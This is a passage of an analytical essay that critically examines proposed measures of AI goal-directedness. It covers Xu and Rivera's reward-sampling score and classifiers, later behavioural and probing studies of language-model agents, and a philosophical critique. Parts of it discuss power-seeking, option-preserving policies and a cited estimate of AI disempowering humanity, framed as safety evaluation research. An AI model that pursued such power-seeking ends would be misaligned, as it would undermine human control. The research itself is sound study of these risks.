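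Counting the pairs of draws that gave the same policy would have been a far better use of the same data. The 10,000 draws form about 50 million pairs. If all policies were equally likely, about 48 of those pairs would match, with a standard deviation of about seven. In general, the expected number of matching pairs is 48 times the average score of the policies that URS produces. An average score of 14 would give almost 670 matching pairs. Even an average of 1.5 would give about 72, more than three standard deviations above the 48 expected by chance.

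The lower end of the reported range is also doubtful because of the birthday problem. If the most common policy came up only once, no two draws matched, which is practically impossible with 10,000 draws from about a million policies. Some of these worlds must have been larger than ten states with four actions, or the range is only approximate. Either way, the sample shows that no small group of policies dominates, but it gives very little evidence about the moderate concentration that would matter for the score.

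### Two versions of the taxi experiment

Taxi is a standard exercise in Gym, OpenAI's collection of environments for reinforcement learning. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four places. The game normally gives 20 points for a correct delivery and deducts 10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off and 1 for any other step. Its 500 states and six actions allow about 10³⁸⁹ policies.

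Xu replaced the game's rewards with random ones and trained agents by Q-learning. This method keeps a table of estimates of the long-run return for each action in each state, and corrects them by trial and error. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. A classifier then predicted from the policy alone whether the rewards had been sparse or dense.

Xu described the first version in a forum post in April 2024, and Xu and Rivera reported a revised one in October. Both used 50 policies of each kind. In both, the better classifiers had a test loss below 0.2 on policies from the same sampling methods, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50%". The results differed on policies from other sources.

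| | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sparse rewards were | only on states that end a run | on 1% of all states |
| Training for each policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Rating of agents trained on the normal game | sparse, but declining after about 10,000 episodes | dense, however long the training |
| Rating of scrambled agents | lower than the originals | about the same as the originals |

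In the post, the ratings matched Xu's intuitions. Agents trained on the normal game, whose large reward comes only at the end, looked like agents trained on sparse rewards. Agents guided by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move, also fit the pattern. Scrambled agents, which had 70 to 80 of their 500 actions changed so that they got stuck in loops and failed Wentworth's test, received lower ratings. The one warning sign was the decline in ratings after 10,000 episodes. Xu worried that classifying an agent might take about as much computation as training it.

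The paper's results contradict this, because ordinary taxi agents now looked like agents trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because the taxi can collect its large reward only once, whereas an agent with a random sparse reward can loop around and collect it repeatedly. The explanation is plausible and also fits the earlier post, where the sparse rewards were on states that end a run, so those agents could also collect a reward only once. But if it is correct, the classifiers were detecting whether an agent returns to its reward, which depends more on the game's rules than on how focused the agent's goal is.

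The classifier could also only label agents "sparse" or "dense", even when they came from neither source. A taxi agent that differs from sparse-reward agents in one obvious way will be labeled "dense", even if it has little in common with dense-reward agents. The extreme ratings therefore don't show that the agent was typical of either group.

### What the taxi classifiers were detecting

The strongest evidence against the classifiers came from the scrambled agents. In the paper, changing 70 to 80 actions left the ratings roughly equal. Xu and Rivera then swapped the actions in pairs throughout each policy, so that 0s became 1s, 1s became 0s, and so on for the other pairs. In Taxi, this swaps north with south and east with west. A taxi that drove towards the passenger now drives away, but a taxi that stayed put usually still does. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera took this as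 strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than Wentworth's kind of coherence, such as how often a policy stays put.

The result of another test is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. For each state where an ordinary taxi agent stayed put, the researchers switched the action, with probability one half, to one that moved. To their surprise, the new policies were rated as dense even more strongly than the originals.

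Xu and Rivera also asked whether Wentworth's definition was the wrong standard. They trained an ordinary taxi agent and checked, every 400 episodes, how far its table was from satisfying the definition, using the average size of

Q(s, a) − γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return for action a in state s. The gap grew during training, when they had expected it to shrink for a goal-directed agent. But Q-learning makes this difference equal to the immediate reward once the estimates are right. The table normally starts at zero, where the gap is zero. In a fully trained table, the four moves each give a gap of 1 and the two other actions nearly always give a gap of 10, for an average of about 4. The gap therefore has to grow as the agent learns a game with a penalty on every step. Wentworth's definition assumes no rewards before the end, so the test has no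 bearing on it, and Xu and Rivera concede that the comparison is probably unfair.

Several choices made the ratings less reliable. Xu and Rivera trained batches of 40 graph networks and kept those with a test loss below 0.6, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 55%. They held back a fifth of their 100 policies for testing, so each test covered only about 20. Because they selected networks by test loss, that loss was no longer an independent check. Training was unreliable in the earlier version as well, where a graph network converged in roughly one run out of eight.

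The settings could change the conclusion. When the classifiers had a higher test loss (about 0.5), those comparing URS with UPS tended to rate the tree-search agents below the ordinary taxi agents, rather than about the same. Putting sparse rewards on 10% of states instead of 1% moved all the ratings closer to "sparse".

The classifiers may also be detecting signs of Q-learning itself. For the comparison of URS with random policies, Xu and Rivera trained the ordinary taxi agents for only ten episodes, to avoid numerical problems. Taxi normally stops an episode after 200 steps, so these agents took at most 2,000 steps, too few to try each of the table's 3,000 entries even once. The classifiers still rated them strongly as URS. Agents with so little training had learned little about driving the taxi, so the classifiers were probably detecting the difference between a table partly filled in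 by Q-learning and one filled in at random. To reduce this risk, Xu and Rivera added tree-search policies to half of the sparse and dense training sets.

A classifier could also partly recognise sparse-reward policies by their aimless behaviour in some states, although the score is meant to be higher for goal-directed behaviour. A passenger's destination never changes during a run, so the 500 states form four separate groups of 125. Sparse rewards fall on one per cent of the states, which is five, and the chance that a given group contains none of them is about 24%. In a group without any, the agent learns from rewards that are nearly zero everywhere. (The paper gives their range as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, but the upper limit must be a misprint.)

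Most of these doubts were avoidable. Taxi has 500 states with known transitions, so an ordinary computer can easily solve it exactly, although Xu and Rivera describe it as too complex for exact methods such as value iteration. Exact solutions would have removed the effects of training from the comparison. They would not have settled the harder question of which taxi policies ought to score highly, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no agreed cases to check the scores against.

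They call the tests on new policies inconclusive and put them in an appendix. The main text nevertheless presents the Gym experiments as further evidence that the definition is measurable, and describes the classifiers in general as properly measuring goal-directedness. The appendix supports only the weaker claim that classifiers can learn to separate two sets of trained policies. Xu also tried CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart. Its states vary continuously, so an agent almost never returns to exactly the same one, and Xu could not define sparse rewards in a way that differed from dense ones.

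### Fine-tuning a language model on a few tokens

The language-model experiment was a first attempt to apply the idea to a large neural network. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

During this kind of training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in the solution, and the loss is higher when the model gives the correct token less probability. The loss covered every token in the "dense" version and only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in the "sparse" versions. Xu and Rivera then trained classifiers on the models' activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) to tell the versions apart.

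The classifiers partly worked on new data. One was trained to separate one-token models from all-token models fine-tuned on GSM8K. On models fine-tuned on Orca-Math, it gave one-token models the highest probability of being sparse, followed by ten-token models and then all-token models. Another classifier, trained only on ten-token and all-token models, rated one-token models as sparser than either. Accuracy exceeded 70% for the dense loss and improved with more training steps. A rerun with a different random seed made almost no difference.

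These results show that the amount of text in the loss leaves a detectable mark that carries over between two mathematics datasets. Whether they have anything to do with sparse rewards is another matter. Write ℓ₁ to ℓ_N for the losses on the N tokens of a solution. The dense loss is their average:

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

If we instead pick one token at random, each ℓ has a 1/N chance of being used, so the expected loss is the same average. The same holds for ten random tokens. All three versions therefore train the model towards the same target and differ only in how noisy each step is. By contrast, making a reward function sparse changes the optimal policy, so an agent rewarded only in state B has a different optimal policy from one rewarded in every state.

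Always training on the same kind of token, such as the final answer, would be closer to a sparse reward. The analogy would still be loose, because the loss is computed from the correct token, while a reward only measures how well the agent's own choice turned out. Xu and Rivera describe ordinary language-model training as a very dense signal for this reason. A simpler explanation of their result is that a model trained on one token per solution has learned less, and less steadily, than a model trained on every token.

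The code printed in the paper raises a further doubt because it selects random positions from the model's predictions and from the correct tokens in separate steps. Unless the selection function picks the same positions both times, the sparse models were learning to match predictions with unrelated tokens, and a classifier could have detected the resulting damage.

Xu and Rivera also tried a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. A classifier labelled it sparse with about 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted this as tentative confirmation, because DPO gets only one signal per text. But in the April post, Xu had predicted that DPO-trained models would not look very coherent, since DPO has no explicit reward function. If either outcome can count in favour of the measure, the test gives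 it little support. DPO also adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens in both answers, so it is sparse only in the number of judgements people supply.

The classifiers also no longer measured the score G, because G depends only on behaviour and activations can differ between models that behave identically. Xu and Rivera caution that the classifiers may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning, and that they tested only one kind of model.

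### Later evaluations start from a known goal

Researchers who evaluated language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly gave the agent a goal and checked how the agent pursued it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues object in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) that earlier measures, including Xu and Rivera's, confuse goal-directedness with ability. An agent that tries hard but plans badly will rarely be near-optimal for any reward function, so its G score will be low.

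Their alternative asks how much of its ability an agent uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

The random result comes from choosing actions uniformly, much like the baseline UPS. The result at full ability is estimated by testing the agent on each part of the task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in those tests. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, with block heights drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. With five blocks available, two random ones average 15 cm in total and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

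A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models could measure a block any number of times, with a random error each time. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure picks up a stable trait. Encouraging instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

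GD applies to one goal that the experimenter has specified, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given models other aims, such as finishing quickly, that compete with careful measuring. G, by contrast, needs no specified goal, but it doesn't identify which goal an agent has. GD is much easier to check than G because the experimenter knows what success looks like.

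Other work measures consistency over time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to redirect it. Systems at the bottom of the scale only react, while those higher up maintain a goal despite distractions. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is not, and they call failures with high variance incoherent. They reported that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or rose with size.

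G does not measure consistency in this sense. In the building with five rooms, a policy that goes to a different outcome from each room has a G of 0, even though it does exactly the same thing on every attempt and so has no variance.

### Looking inside the agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined a behavioural test of a language model with an examination of its activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a marked square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text, and the researchers compared its moves with the best moves, which they found by exact search.

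The model's moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, didn't significantly change its accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually heading right. A comparison with UPS includes no such check.

The model was less reliable when the grid contained a distraction. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Moves towards the key are mistakes under the stated goal if they lengthen the route. Counting reward functions would penalise them less, because a policy that collects the key on its way is optimal for some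 functions that reward both the key and the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid 82.5% of the time, and 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

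That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. When the goal lies diagonally from the agent in an open grid, two of the four moves bring the agent closer, so a random move fits a reconstructed map about half the time. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one, getting about 87% of them right on average. We would expect the reverse if the model used the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to reducing the probe's blurred output to a single square each for the agent and the goal.

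The activations also held some information about future moves. A probe on activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time. Predictions of five moves in a row were most accurate with activations recorded before the reasoning began, but were right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers altered activations to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if all layers were altered at once.

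Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, obtained stronger causal evidence in a different setting. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked for a representation of the next task in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They found 122 heads whose combined output identified the next task in over 90% of cases three tokens before the model began to write it.

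When the researchers copied this output into the middle of a program in another language, the model carried out the same task up to 96% of the time, using different code. The same goal led to different actions in different circumstances, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal. But the model could also get the task information without these heads. Blocking all 122 from reading the task left its performance largely intact, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. The goals were also short-term steps spelled out in the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about aims a model might have of its own.

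### Nobody appears to have repeated the count

Researchers still cite Xu and Rivera's paper but disagree on how to classify its method. Arghal and colleagues list it among behavioural evaluations, while Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), class it as mechanistic. Neither Arghal's group nor Everitt and colleagues sampled reward functions to see how many a policy was optimal for. No later study appears to have repeated that approach, even in small environments, where it takes little compute.

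Language models pose a specific obstacle, because every policy gets the same score if each state is the text so far. Grids like those of Arghal and colleagues avoid this, and a computer can quickly solve them for thousands of random reward functions. But researchers would need the model's move from every square, including those it never visits on its way to the goal. They would also have to decide whether to state a destination in the prompt. If they did, the score would mostly reflect how well the model follows instructions, but otherwise the model might have no reason to go anywhere.

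## Whether being optimal for many goals shows that a policy has one

The experiments can't settle whether a high score is evidence of a goal, because nobody had agreed cases to check the scores against. The case for the score therefore rests on an argument, which Xu and Rivera give in a few sentences. Set out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. Behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that some goal predicts it well.
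2. The more reward functions a policy is optimal for, the better a goal predicts it.
3. Random policies are rarely optimal for many reward functions.
4. So a policy with a high score is probably goal-directed.

The claim about random policies holds, since a random policy has at most a one in 4,096 chance of scoring 4,096 or more. But a score that high only rules out chance. It doesn't show that the policy has a goal, because a habit such as always taking the leftmost door can score just as highly.

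The claim about prediction is less secure. Suppose we sample rewards in the building with five rooms and eight doors so that the kitchen is the best outcome for half of them and the garden for one in twenty. The policy that always goes to the kitchen then scores 16,384, and the one that always goes to the garden scores about 1,638. Yet anyone who knows that an agent wants the garden can predict every door it will take, however rare that goal is.

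A more charitable reading compares two observers who don't know the system's goal. One assumes that the system pursues some goal from the stated distribution, and the other assumes that it acts at random. G is the ratio of the first observer's probability for the whole policy to the second's, so a high score does mean that assuming a goal predicts the policy better than assuming randomness. But this reading also narrows the idea of goal-directedness, since an agent with an unusual goal counts as less goal-directed than an agent with a common one.

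### A simple goal with a score near zero

If the reward in the two-state world is 1 for staying in either state and 0 for moving, "stay, stay" is the only optimal policy at any discount factor. "Don't move" is about as simple as a goal can be, and a guard ordered to stay wherever he is posted has this goal. But the policy scores only 0.12 at γ = 0.9, and its score falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, because the two rewards for staying are seldom nearly equal when they are drawn independently.

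One reply is that a high score is evidence of a goal, but nothing follows from a low one. This is logically correct, but it doesn't fit how the score is meant to be used. Xu and Rivera suggest adding goal-directedness to the evaluations that developers run on potentially dangerous new models, where a low score would be reassuring. In *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, Xu roughly estimates the chance that AI disempowers humanity this century, given transformative AI, at 60% if AI systems are goal-directed and 30% if they aren't. Someone who shared those estimates and trusted a mistaken low score would halve their estimate of the risk.

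A second reply is to change the prior. Suppose that in some draws the reward depends only on the action, so staying earns one reward in every state and switching earns another. "Stay, stay" is optimal in half of these draws. With γ near 1, its score reaches 1 only when these draws make up half of all draws, and at that share the score of the two policies that settle in one state falls to 0.71.

The repair requires a much smaller change in a larger world. For example, a world might have ten states and four actions, including "stay", that mean the same thing in every state. If rewards depend only on the action in 1% of draws, the policy of staying everywhere is optimal in at least 1 in 400 draws and scores at least 2,600. No other policy's score falls by more than 1%.

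The same reweighting can give any policy a high score. If we put 1% of the weight on a reward function tailored to an arbitrary list of actions, that list scores over 10,000. So we need a rule for which reward functions should get extra weight, and simplicity is the obvious candidate.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planning method, which may be a bad one. They show that observers can't recover the two separately from a policy, even with a reasonable simplicity prior. For example, an agent that maximises a reward for staying behaves exactly like one that minimises a reward for moving, and neither description is much longer than the other. Acting on some of the wrong answers that the prior doesn't rule out would lead to large losses.

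Even so, a simplicity prior can raise the score of "stay, stay", because URS assumes that every agent plans perfectly, so only the reward function is unknown. But we couldn't tell from the higher score whether the agent values staying put or wants to be in B and has never learned how to get there.

Some goals can't be expressed as rewards on states or transitions, so no prior over such rewards includes them. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of a person who wants to play the whole of a great song. Playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest wouldn't satisfy this person. A reward function can express the goal only if the states record which notes the person has played. For a song, it is easy to define the states this way once we know that the song matters.

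### Suiting many goals and being able to pursue any of them

Xu and Rivera expect a goal-directed policy to be good at many reward functions because this would show an ability to generalise "across states in the environment and across tasks". They add that such a policy would need to adapt to new circumstances and would probably have to choose actions for their consequences.

The part about states is right. A policy that reaches the garden from all five rooms does generalise across starting points, which is why it scores highly. But the part about tasks is wrong, because a fixed policy does the same thing whatever the reward function is. "Switch, stay" is optimal for 34% of reward functions at γ = 0.9 because all of those functions favour going to B and remaining there. The agent would still go to B if somebody wanted it in A.

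An agent that can pursue different goals needs the goal as an input. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies goal-conditioned policies, which choose an action based on the history so far and a stated goal. The goals are sequences of conditions, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The program in URS that receives a reward function and works out what to do is similarly flexible, though the individual policies it produces are not.

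We can try to make the score reflect flexibility by including the instruction in the state. Suppose an agent in the five-room building is told which of the eight outcomes to reach, and always obeys. There are then 40 states, one for each combination of room and instruction. If each outcome has a single reward, the obedient agent scores 0 because it goes to different outcomes from different states. An agent that ignores its instructions and always walks to the garden gets the highest possible score, 8³⁹.

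If each outcome instead has a separate reward under each instruction, both agents score 8³². So does an agent that goes to the kitchen whenever it hears "garden", provided it does so from every room. The score doesn't measure obedience, because the rewards are unrelated to what the instructions mean.

The distinction matters because success at many stated goals is evidence about what an agent has learned. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give goals to a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent and observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves. To learn how often pressing a button opens a door, for example, we can offer the agent two goals: that the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or that it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent picks the likelier goal. If the door opens 30% of the time,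 the agent's choice changes when k reaches 30.

Their guarantee allows for imperfect agents. Let p be the true probability of some transition and n the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

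For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.033 when n is 501.

They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

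None of this works on a fixed policy, because it takes the same first action whichever goals we give it. Being optimal for a third of all reward functions is therefore no substitute for succeeding at a third of all tasks on request. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues note, it does not establish whether the agent uses that information to plan.

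Xu and Rivera also suggest that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable over many rearrangements of a reward function. The term "retargetable" comes from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which applies it to the process that trains a policy and explicitly not to the trained policy. A process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed rearrangement of its inputs makes it favour the second set in every case where it had favoured the first.

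In one example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A utility maximiser that chooses death will choose the cherry if we swap the utilities of those two outcomes, but a decision rule that picks death whatever its inputs isn't retargetable.

A policy that remains optimal when we rearrange the rewards is like the stubborn chooser, since its behaviour doesn't change in response. If a training process returned the same policy for nearly every reward function, that policy would have a very high draw probability, but the process would be hard to retarget. This is the opposite of the suggested relationship. Retargetability would be a poor test of goal-directedness in any case. A chooser that picks among the three outcomes at random trivially counts as retargetable from death to fruit, because it never favours death over fruit.

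### Keeping options open

Many goals require an agent to stay alive and mobile, so a policy might score highly only because it preserves its options, even if it has no goal to use them for. Xu and Rivera treat the overlap with power-seeking as support for their measure, which makes this worry more serious.

In one version of the choice between the street and the hall, the hall leads to nine destinations, including the garden, and the street is the tenth. The destinations have independent rewards, and delays don't matter. An agent that wants the garden scores 1.8, and an agent that wants the street scores 0.2. Both have one clear goal, but the first scores nine times as much because its route keeps nine destinations within reach.

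The cause is the baseline. URS sends an agent to the street and to the garden one time in ten each, with no preference for the route that keeps more options open. An agent that chooses at random takes the street half the time and finds the garden only one time in 18. Reaching the garden takes two correct choices, so it is better evidence against chance. That is a fair reason for the garden-goer to score higher, but it doesn't make the street-goer's score of 0.2 any more accurate, since that score would suggest that its behaviour is less purposeful than a random agent's.

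We can also let the agent wait in the hall forever, and give the hall its own reward. Waiting there keeps every room within reach but uses none of them. This policy scores 1.82, the same as going on to the garden. The score doesn't favour keeping options open over using them, but it also doesn't penalise an agent that never uses them, because the hall counts as one more place an agent might want to be.

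Keeping options open doesn't show that a policy has a goal, either. The random chooser that Turner and Tadepalli describe gets one of the two fruits two thirds of the time, so it usually survives even though it has no preferences.

### Lookup tables and planners

One machine might work out the way to the garden from each room, while another looks up the right door in a list that someone else prepared. If both take the same door in every room, they get the same score. Xu and Rivera accept this for the definition itself, which they call "agnostic about the agent's internal structure".

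Dennett would answer that the machinery doesn't matter as long as we can predict what the system does from the goal. This is easiest to accept when the list of states is complete, because then the two machines could not differ in any further situation. In practice the list is never complete. Someone may repaint or move a door, and the planner will find the new way to the garden while the table gives the old answer. Xu and Rivera mention a causal approach that uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

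We can apply the same idea to the score by adding the changed circumstances to the list of states. Suppose the eight doors in each room can come in any order, and the agent sees the order. There are 40,320 orders, so five rooms give 201,600 states. An agent that always takes the leftmost door now scores 0. A table with one entry per room also scores 0, because its chosen door leads to different outcomes in different orders. An agent that always finds the garden still scores very high.

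A sufficiently large table would still match the planner. At three bits per entry it would take up about 76 kilobytes, which a modern computer can easily store. But the table grows with every circumstance we add, while the instruction "find the door to the garden" stays the same length. No table could cover every circumstance in a realistic world, so broad success there would be evidence of something that works like planning. This is a reason to measure behaviour over a very wide range of states, but the worlds that Xu and Rivera solved exactly had only ten states.

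Xu and Rivera's taxi experiment happened to compare the two kinds of machine, because the ordinary taxi agents were literal lookup tables and the others used tree search. They predicted that their classifiers would rate the tree-search agents as more goal-directed, but the ratings were about the same. This isn't a failure for a measure of behaviour, since agents that drive alike should get similar scores. The prediction makes sense only for a measure that responds to search itself.

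The classifiers that Xu and Rivera trained on a language model's activations could respond to such a difference. They describe their method as focusing on the "mechanistic internals" of a policy, which is true of these classifiers but not of the ratio G, and a success for one doesn't count as a success for the other. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* sensibly argues that researchers will eventually have to rely on internal structure, but that it helps to know first which property of behaviour the structure is supposed to produce.

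### Short-sighted policies

An AI system that pursues only immediate reward seems less dangerous than one with long-term plans, and a useful score would distinguish the two. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that this score does. A short-sighted policy takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. If that action is optimal, its reward must be very high, and many other policies that take the same action in that state will also be optimal there. The short-sighted policy is only one of many, so its draw probability must be low.

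Every policy shares its action in a given state with many others. In a world with ten states and four actions, any action in any state belongs to 262,144 policies, a quarter of the total, whether it serves a short-term or a long-term aim. Those policies differ in the other nine states, and without ties only one of them can be optimal in every state for a given reward function. So we can't infer a policy's draw probability from the number of policies that share its action in one state.

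Setting γ to 0 tests this directly, because it makes every optimal policy completely short-sighted. With independent transition rewards, URS then produces every policy equally often, as it did in the two-state world, so every policy scores exactly 1. These scores are no worse than chance, but they carry no information, because a short-sighted agent with random rewards is indistinguishable from an agent with no rewards.

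A weaker version of the argument holds. Short-sighted agents scored at γ = 0.9 still average 1, the same as random policies. Agents that are optimal at γ = 0.9 average 1.27 in the two-state world, so short-sighted agents do score lower on average there.

Even this depends on the rewards being independent for each transition. With state rewards in the two-state world, an agent at γ = 0 goes to the better state and stays there, just as a far-sighted agent would. The two policies that settle in one state each score 2, the highest score in that setting. The garden policy, with its 4,096, is another example. The run ends when the agent goes through a door, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose the same doors.

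Xu and Rivera add that their experiments give preliminary evidence that high-scoring policies pursue long-term reward, at least with a discount factor of 0.9. But they computed the optimal policies with that discount factor, so those policies were far-sighted by construction.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. Such an agent does not need a world model. When an agent must complete several sub-goals in order, its choices start to reveal what it knows about the environment. Tests with longer sequences of goals could therefore detect foresight that a score computed in a one-step world would miss.

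### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

These objections do not rule out a better score. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no score can objectively measure goal-directedness, because any score describes the fit between a system and the formal model somebody chose for it.

They mainly criticize the best-goal measure of MacDermott and colleagues, starting with awkward cases. A mouse in a maze with no cheese can't do better or worse at finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. A stone can't move, so its "choices" are as good as any others. G handles cases like the stone well, because when a system's actions make no difference, every policy is equally likely under both sampling methods and scores 1.

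We also have to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same run fits all of these. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name the goal, but less serious for G, which adds up the reward functions that fit without requiring us to choose one. The problem returns when we decide which outcomes count as different states, and that decision can change a score almost without limit.

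Agents that respond to each other pose a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modelling this quickly becomes intractable. The score has the same weakness. We can treat a second mouse with fixed habits as part of the environment, but if it learns and adapts, the transition probabilities change, and so does the set of optimal policies.

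They discuss Xu and Rivera under a different heading, among people who look for goals inside a system. They describe Xu and Rivera as training classifiers on activations from models with sparse and dense losses, and claiming that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness. This describes the language-model experiment fairly but omits the ratio G, so their objections apply only to the classifiers. They object that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so what a classifier learns from one may not carry over to another. They also object that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow.

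To show that goals can't be identified in this way, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that a network doesn't encode its goal directly.

The experiment is weak evidence for that. Anyone could identify the task by running a network on a few examples, so the weights determine the answer and the classifiers failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the type of classifier may explain the failure, though they think the cause is more fundamental. Xu and Rivera used activations instead of weights, and their classifiers partly carried over from one mathematics dataset to another. Those results have other problems, but this experiment doesn't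 explain them.

The philosophical part of the case is stronger. Xu and Rivera appeal to Dennett, for whom attributing a goal is a way of predicting a system, so several attributions can be equally good if they predict equally well in their own contexts. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that anyone who starts from this view has given up on measuring an objective property, and so can't treat the score as the amount of goal-directedness inside the system. They add that people who probe for intentional behaviour will of course find it. That goes too far for G, at least, because 32,760 of the 32,768 policies in the building with five rooms score 0.

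Their own proposal is to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the agents' goals are, so that researchers could look at features such as persistence directly. They acknowledge the strong objection that the ways people use AI agents keep changing, so today's simulations may not resemble future conditions.

They also consider the reply that such measures are useful heuristics even if goal-directedness is elusive in theory. They are open to it, as long as researchers state their models' assumptions and use the models only where they fit. G can easily meet the first condition. Once we specify the states, the discount factor, the distribution of rewards and the random baseline, anyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same number.

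Whether it is useful to say that a policy has a goal depends on what that lets us predict. Suppose we start out thinking URS and UPS equally likely, then see an agent go to the garden from four of the five rooms. The odds are now 512 to 1 in favour of URS, and the chance that the agent goes to the garden from the last room is 99.8%. Before it gets there, we change the order of the doors and let it see the new order. If it still goes to the garden, we were right to predict this from a goal, and would have been wrong if we had assumed a habit of taking the leftmost door. If it takes the leftmost door and ends up in the street, its high score was misleading, and we would have learned this without settling whether goals are objective.
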